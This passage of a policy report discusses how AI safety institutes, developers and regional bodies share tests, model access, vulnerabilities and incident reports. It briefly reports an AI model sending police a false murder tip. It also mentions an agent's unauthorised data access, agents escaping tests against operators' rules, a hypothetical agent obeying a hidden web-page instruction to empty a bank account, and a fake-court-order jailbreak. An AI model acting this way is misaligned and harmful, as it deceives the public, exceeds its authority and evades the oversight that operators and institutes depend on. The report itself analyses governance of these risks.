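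A single project would be the safest way to begin. The Network could ask a Chinese laboratory to help test whether safeguards hold in Mandarin, using a downloadable model and publishing everything. Both sides would get better reviewers, and if the work went badly, the cooperation would end with the project. The greater difficulty may be political. The American institute has described its purpose in the Network as partly to counter authoritarian influence, and China might not accept a lower status than Kenya's.

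### Members, advisers or neither

There are good reasons to include developers. They know more about their models than anyone else, and they decide who can test most of them before release. They could also help evaluators design standard tests, classify dangerous capabilities and specify what a model's documentation should contain.

Companies could shape the tests of their own models, possibly without anybody acting in bad faith. Suppose a developer's engineers sit on the group that maintains a set of hacking puzzles and want their model to look safe. They study every puzzle their model solves and point out that some were easier than intended because the answer was visible in a file. The group removes those puzzles. The engineers have less reason to check the puzzles their model failed, some of which may have been impossible because of a mistake like the misnamed file in the Network's agent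 exercise. After several rounds, the model appears less capable of hacking than it is, although every correction was justified.

Excluding companies from membership doesn't remove this pressure. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer (2024) reports concerns about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check, and notes that institutes need good relations with companies to get access to models. Digital Watch reports that many members of Japan's institute, including leaders, work part-time and keep their jobs in industry. This gives the institute up-to-date expertise and also brings in the companies' point of view.

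Adan and colleagues recommended admitting companies only as observers, and only to working groups that need their expertise. A group that set the Network's priorities would not necessarily include them. Members could take companies' advice through formal consultations, which leave a record. Before letting a company take part, they could also require it to honour the safety promises it made at the White House and in Seoul.

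They advised against asking companies to give the whole Network pre-release access to their models. Some members have weaker cybersecurity than others, and one, the EU, can regulate the developers it would be learning about. The British and American institutes got access through their own agreements, partly because they could put more pressure on companies operating in their countries, a power the Network lacks. Under this advice, most members still depend on what those two institutes can tell them.

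The companies also have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has no government members. Its members can discuss unreleased models without a regulator present, but outsiders have even less reason to trust tests that developers wrote on their own. The observer arrangement seems the better compromise, provided governments keep the final say over the questions and publish the changes companies request.

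### Regional groups

Countries might also take part through a regional group. Germany and Italy already do this in the Network through the EU's seat, while France has a separate seat. In July 2026 an Atlantic Council commentary called for regional networks that would develop expertise in local conditions and contribute to shared international standards. The commentary said that strengthening regional capacity might be more valuable than building isolated national institutes, and gave the Smart Africa AI Council as an early example.

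The Southeast Asian regional association ASEAN is building the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which its leaders established in a declaration adopted at a summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) lists ten countries that adopted the declaration, including Singapore, Laos and Myanmar. The list omits Timor-Leste, which became ASEAN's eleventh member at the same summit.

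The new network is supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national and regional safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left ministers to work out how to run and fund it. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* describes a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur that would coordinate programmes and organise joint activities, starting in early 2026. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration that January, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). But the network was still not fully in place in July, when ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said in Shanghai that it would be "formally established within this year" (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

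The functions in these accounts do not include running tests, so the region would have to rely mainly on Singapore for them. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the international Network, and its institute has already helped lead the Network's tests in ten languages. If Laos wanted to know whether a chatbot gave safe medical advice in Lao, the secretariat could find nurses to write and mark the questions, and Singapore could run the test. Laos would not need to build its own institute, but it would have to wait until Singapore had time.

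Singapore is also the only link between the two networks that doesn't depend on a new agreement. Money-laundering rules spread partly through regional bodies with a recognised place in the global system, but ASEAN's network has no comparable role in the international one. It does plan to work with outsiders, and US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) mentions industry and ASEAN's "Dialogue Partners", the governments with which ASEAN has regular formal relations. The partners include seven of the international Network's ten members, as well as China and India.

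Japan was the first to act. According to ASEAN, Kao proposed at a meeting in Hanoi that ASEAN and Japan work together on safe AI through the new network. Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, highlighted the launch of a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership at a summit in Manila in November 2026. The partnership could bring the international Network's methods to countries outside it.

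China is also offering cooperation. In September its officials met representatives of all eleven ASEAN members in Nanning to discuss regional rules on AI safety. Vietnam, which had signed the agreement to establish WAICO two months earlier, proposed joint research and shared risk assessment methods, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). In Shanghai, Kao had also called for closer coordination with China on standards and safety norms.

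Southeast Asia could therefore be where evaluators first compare the Network's methods with Chinese ones, by running both on the same model in Thai or Vietnamese. The region could also split between the two. A single ASEAN seat in the international Network would be harder to arrange. ASEAN works by consensus, so its eleven governments would have to agree on a position before their representative could take one.

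## What members share, and who can stop it

Members of the Network can share only some of what they know, depending on who owns the information and how much damage a leak would do. Britain's institute can share a test it wrote, but it needs a developer's permission to show anyone an unreleased model.

| | Who owns it | Who can refuse | Cost of a leak | What an outsider loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
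| Test methods | The institute or researchers who wrote them | The authors | Developers can train on the questions; a few tests describe dangerous techniques | The time and money it takes to write its own |
| Results | The tester, often jointly with the developer | Either, depending on their contract | Criminals learn which model would help them most; the developer may lose sales | A way to tell which model to avoid |
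| Access to models | The developer | The developer, or its home state by order or pressure | Rivals copy the model, or thieves run it without safeguards | The chance to find problems before release |
| New vulnerabilities | Whoever found the flaw and whoever makes the flawed product | Either | Attackers use the flaw before anyone fixes it | Time to protect itself |
| Incident reports | The developer and the organisation it harmed | Either, unless a law compels them | Lawsuits, embarrassment and sometimes imitation | A warning that it may be a victim too |

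A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody get past a model's safeguards or break into other software. Revealing one is dangerous for a few weeks, until someone fixes it. A stolen model stays dangerous until models that anyone can download are as capable. Members therefore have good reason to keep vulnerabilities private for a while and unreleased models private for longer, but little reason to hide most of their methods.

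Britain's AI Security Institute roughly follows this pattern. Its testers tell developers about the problems they find, and the developers try to fix them and report back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The public later gets a summary, such as the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combines two years of results into general trends. The institute shares its methods more freely, and in June 2026 it released part of the software behind its evaluations.

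### How Britain lost and regained access

Access is the easiest of the five to take away, because someone at the developer and someone in its home government must both agree every time. Britain had trouble with both in 2026.

Anthropic gave the British institute a preview of its Mythos model, and in April the institute reported that Mythos was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic describes these as two forms of one model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners.

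By then nobody could use either model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Five members of the US Senate (2026) wrote in a letter to the administration that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order after eighteen days. The senators accepted that officials might have had a real security concern, but complained that companies and allies couldn't predict what the government would do next.

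On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only. The following week the Financial Times reported that the British institute hadn't received it for testing, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave no public reason. The company said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

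Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior US official, whose explanation began "Because they're American companies", said the aim was to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the White House had the same policy for every new frontier model.

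On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

Some of this story is on the record, and some of it rests on anonymous officials:

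| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Washington cut off foreign users in June | Five senators, in a published letter |
| Britain's institute lacked Mythos 5.1 at its release | The institute's director, who wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had it |
| The White House asked developers to hold models back | An unnamed US official, to Politico; an unnamed British official, to Bloomberg |
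| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of such a request | Nobody on the record; some British officials suspected it |
| Washington withdrew the request | The Telegraph; the White House and both companies did not immediately comment |
| The institute is testing the latest models | Narayan, in public |

The director, Henry de Zoete, made his statement in a letter to Parliament, which ITPro quotes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The suspicion about Anthropic's motive comes from the Financial Times, as reported by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports the American side's silence.

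Narayan's announcement was also narrower than the headlines. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. In January, when an MP asked which developers had provided their newest models, Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell when the institute loses access or whether its access has been fully restored.

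The Americans have a sensible reason for going first. A model that can find holes in government networks will find them for anyone who has it, so a government would want to close its own holes before more people get the model. But going first limits what the second tester can do. Suppose a developer allows 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If both institutes start on the first day, each has 30 days. If the Americans take the first 25, the British have five, and anything they find on the last day will reach the developer too late to fix before release.

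Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by The Next Web, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The British government has shown little interest in doing so. When asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, a minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

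A British law would have helped less than Newton-Rex hopes. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. Even the European Union, which has powers over frontier developers, needed months of talks before its cybersecurity agency could start testing the older Mythos 5 in September.

Because Mythos 5.1 was withheld from Britain, the Network's other members could hope to hear about it only from the American institute. Kenya would have had much less to bargain with than Britain, which could send a minister to argue its case and had a well-funded institute whose work American companies valued.

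Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote in September that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than two years was "unserious". The October reversal is fairly weak evidence against his view. When Bloomberg asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

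### What developers tell one another

Developers can share some things without any government taking part. The Frontier Model Forum, which launched in July 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate members' models; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a company may use what it receives only for safety and security.

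Suppose a Microsoft tester finds that a request written as a fake court order gets several companies' models to explain how to disable a power station's alarms. Microsoft can send the exact wording to the other five members. They can train their models to refuse the request and add it to their own tests, but they can't use it to make a more attractive product. xAI, which is not a member, would have to discover the problem itself.

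The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test data for questions that could serve either research or an attack. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements in its members' security, but outsiders cannot verify that, because it has published no count of the exchanges and no example of a flaw that a company fixed because a competitor warned it.

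Members may also be sharing information for commercial reasons. An online article, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models by training new models on their models' answers. Stopping this copying protects the members' sales. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, argued in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that copying is also a safety problem because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards.

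Competition law limits what members can share and agree to. Six rivals that regularly exchange confidential information somewhat resemble a cartel, which the law is meant to prevent. Sharing a jailbreak with a competitor is probably legal. An agreement among all six to delay their next models by three months might save lives, but it would also keep better products off the market, and a court could find it illegal. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and on whether the public could obtain what companies tell the government in confidence.

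In its brief, the Forum also warns governments not to make voluntary sharing trigger compulsory reports, because companies would then share less. Experience in American aviation suggests this argument has some merit, though it is also convenient for companies. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't use those reports to punish them. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports so other pilots can learn from them, while the Forum publishes nothing comparable.

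### Inspections by other nuclear operators

Nuclear operators go further than AI developers by inspecting one another. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, they realised that one bad accident could turn the public against every plant in the world. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nearly all commercial reactors. It works beside the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members are governments.

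In a WANO peer review, a team of engineers from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant. They watch people work, ask questions and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. A Finnish engineer at a Slovak plant might notice that the night shift silences a certain alarm before checking what set it off. The team tells the plant's managers what it found and writes a confidential report for the operator. The public doesn't see the report, and WANO generally doesn't give it to regulators. Confidentiality is meant to encourage staff to speak more freely, since nobody will use their answers against them.

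The Agency offers a more open alternative. Its own teams inspect plants at a government's invitation, and it publishes their reports after 90 days unless the government objects.

It is hard to say how much safer the private reviews have made nuclear power. According to WANO's figures, the rate of unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell by more than half between 1990 and the mid-2000s. But regulators also tightened their rules and operators bought better equipment in those years. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a WANO member when a tsunami wrecked three of the plant's reactors in 2011. WANO's members concluded that their reviews had focused on preventing accidents and had not covered enough about coping with one. They widened the reviews and made them more frequent.

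An American case shows more clearly when private criticism works. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) studies the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had done similar reviews since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its reviewers criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the managers changed little. In 1987 the government's regulator closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The owner dealt with the problems only after a regulator had shown that it could shut the plant.

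AI developers would find this kind of review harder to accept. Finnish and Slovak power stations sell to largely separate customers, so a visiting engineer has little to gain from the host's secrets. An OpenAI engineer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic could come home with knowledge worth billions of dollars. Independent reviewers would solve that problem, and the outside auditors that the White House Accord calls for might fill that role. They would still lack the backing of a regulator with the power to shut down operations, which is what finally made the owner of Peach Bottom act.

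### Incident reports

Nuclear power has private reviews for everyday faults, but a treaty covers accidents that threaten neighbouring countries. Soviet officials said nothing in public about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days after the accident. Within five months, governments had adopted the treaty, which obliges a country to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders.

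AI has no such treaty. The OECD has done the most to prepare a common format for reports. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), it defined an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) then listed 29 details for a report to cover. The format is voluntary, but anyone who uses it must provide seven of those details.

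The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents in news stories, so it misses those that companies keep secret. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. The company had waited more than two months to tell the police, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The OECD's monitor could not have recorded the incident during that time.

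Within days the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must report and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how officials would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report.

A week later, on 16 October, three US agencies published guidance that sounded much less strict. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they asked developers to obey existing laws on reporting cyberattacks, but made it voluntary to tell the American institute and the National Security Agency about AI agents that had escaped control. They also recommended telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. A company that read both documents could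 reasonably conclude that it was politically obliged to report, even though in many cases no law required it.

The agencies also count different events from the OECD, so adding their reports together would miscount both control incidents and harms. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security. If an agent breaks out of a test and touches nothing outside, that is a control incident under the American definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's, since it harmed nobody. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it by emptying someone's bank account, the theft meets the OECD's definition but not the American one, because somebody instructed the agent.

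Other governments are writing their own rules. EU law already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Australia wants companies to report agents that go out of control to both its cyber intelligence agency and the affected organisation, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). One reason is a recent incident in which OpenAI apologised to Australians for unauthorised access to Medicare statistics and for its delay in telling them.

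Unlike the American demand, the Australian plan would also inform the victim. If an American company's AI agent damaged a hospital in Nairobi, a report to Washington would help the hospital only if someone passed it on. The Paris Call's signatories have only promised to explore a mechanism that might pass on such reports.

### One finding, three levels of sharing

A sharing rule could settle in advance who hears about a discovery and when. Suppose British testers are examining an unreleased American model with its safeguards off. In eight of ten attempts, the model uses a previously unknown flaw to take over a type of controller that opens and closes valves in water plants. Utilities in 60 countries use the controller, including one in Lima.

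| Level | Who learns | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who can fix it | The developer and the controller's manufacturer | The model's actions, the flaw and the full logs | Day 1 |
| Those at risk | Cyber agencies and water utilities in all 60 countries, other developers, the Network's members | Which controller is in danger and how to protect it, but not how the attack works | Day 3 |
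| Everyone | The public, including researchers and the UN's Scientific Panel | What the model could do, how the testers measured it and what has changed | After the repair, or on day 90 at the latest |

On day 3, the engineers in Lima learn that they should disconnect their controllers from the internet. They do so that afternoon and operate the valves by hand. The manufacturer issues a fix on day 30. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, and on day 45 the testers try again with its safeguards on. The model fails in all 50 attempts, though its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The developer releases the model, and the testers publish their account once most utilities have installed the fix.

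The second level is the hardest to get right. If it covered only the Network's members, the warning would be less likely to leak, but Lima would hear nothing until the public did. If each government has a one per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten governments and about 45 per cent with 60. Whoever writes the warning should therefore assume that criminals will read it, and send it to everyone who owns the controller.

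Software security researchers already set final deadlines for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a manufacturer that was slow to repair a flaw could leave its customers unaware of it for a year.

In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar to the first two levels. It kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a closed network of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, whereas under the invented rule anyone who owned the controller would get the warning, even if the developer had never heard of them.

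The testers and the developer could write all three levels into their contract, so that neither could later change its mind. The US government wouldn't be a party to that contract and could still ask the developer to withhold the model, as it reportedly did in September. The British testers might then never find the flaw. If the government stepped in on day 2, after the testers had found the flaw, it could still press the developer to keep quiet about the model. But the flaw is in the controller, so the testers could warn Lima about it without mentioning the model.
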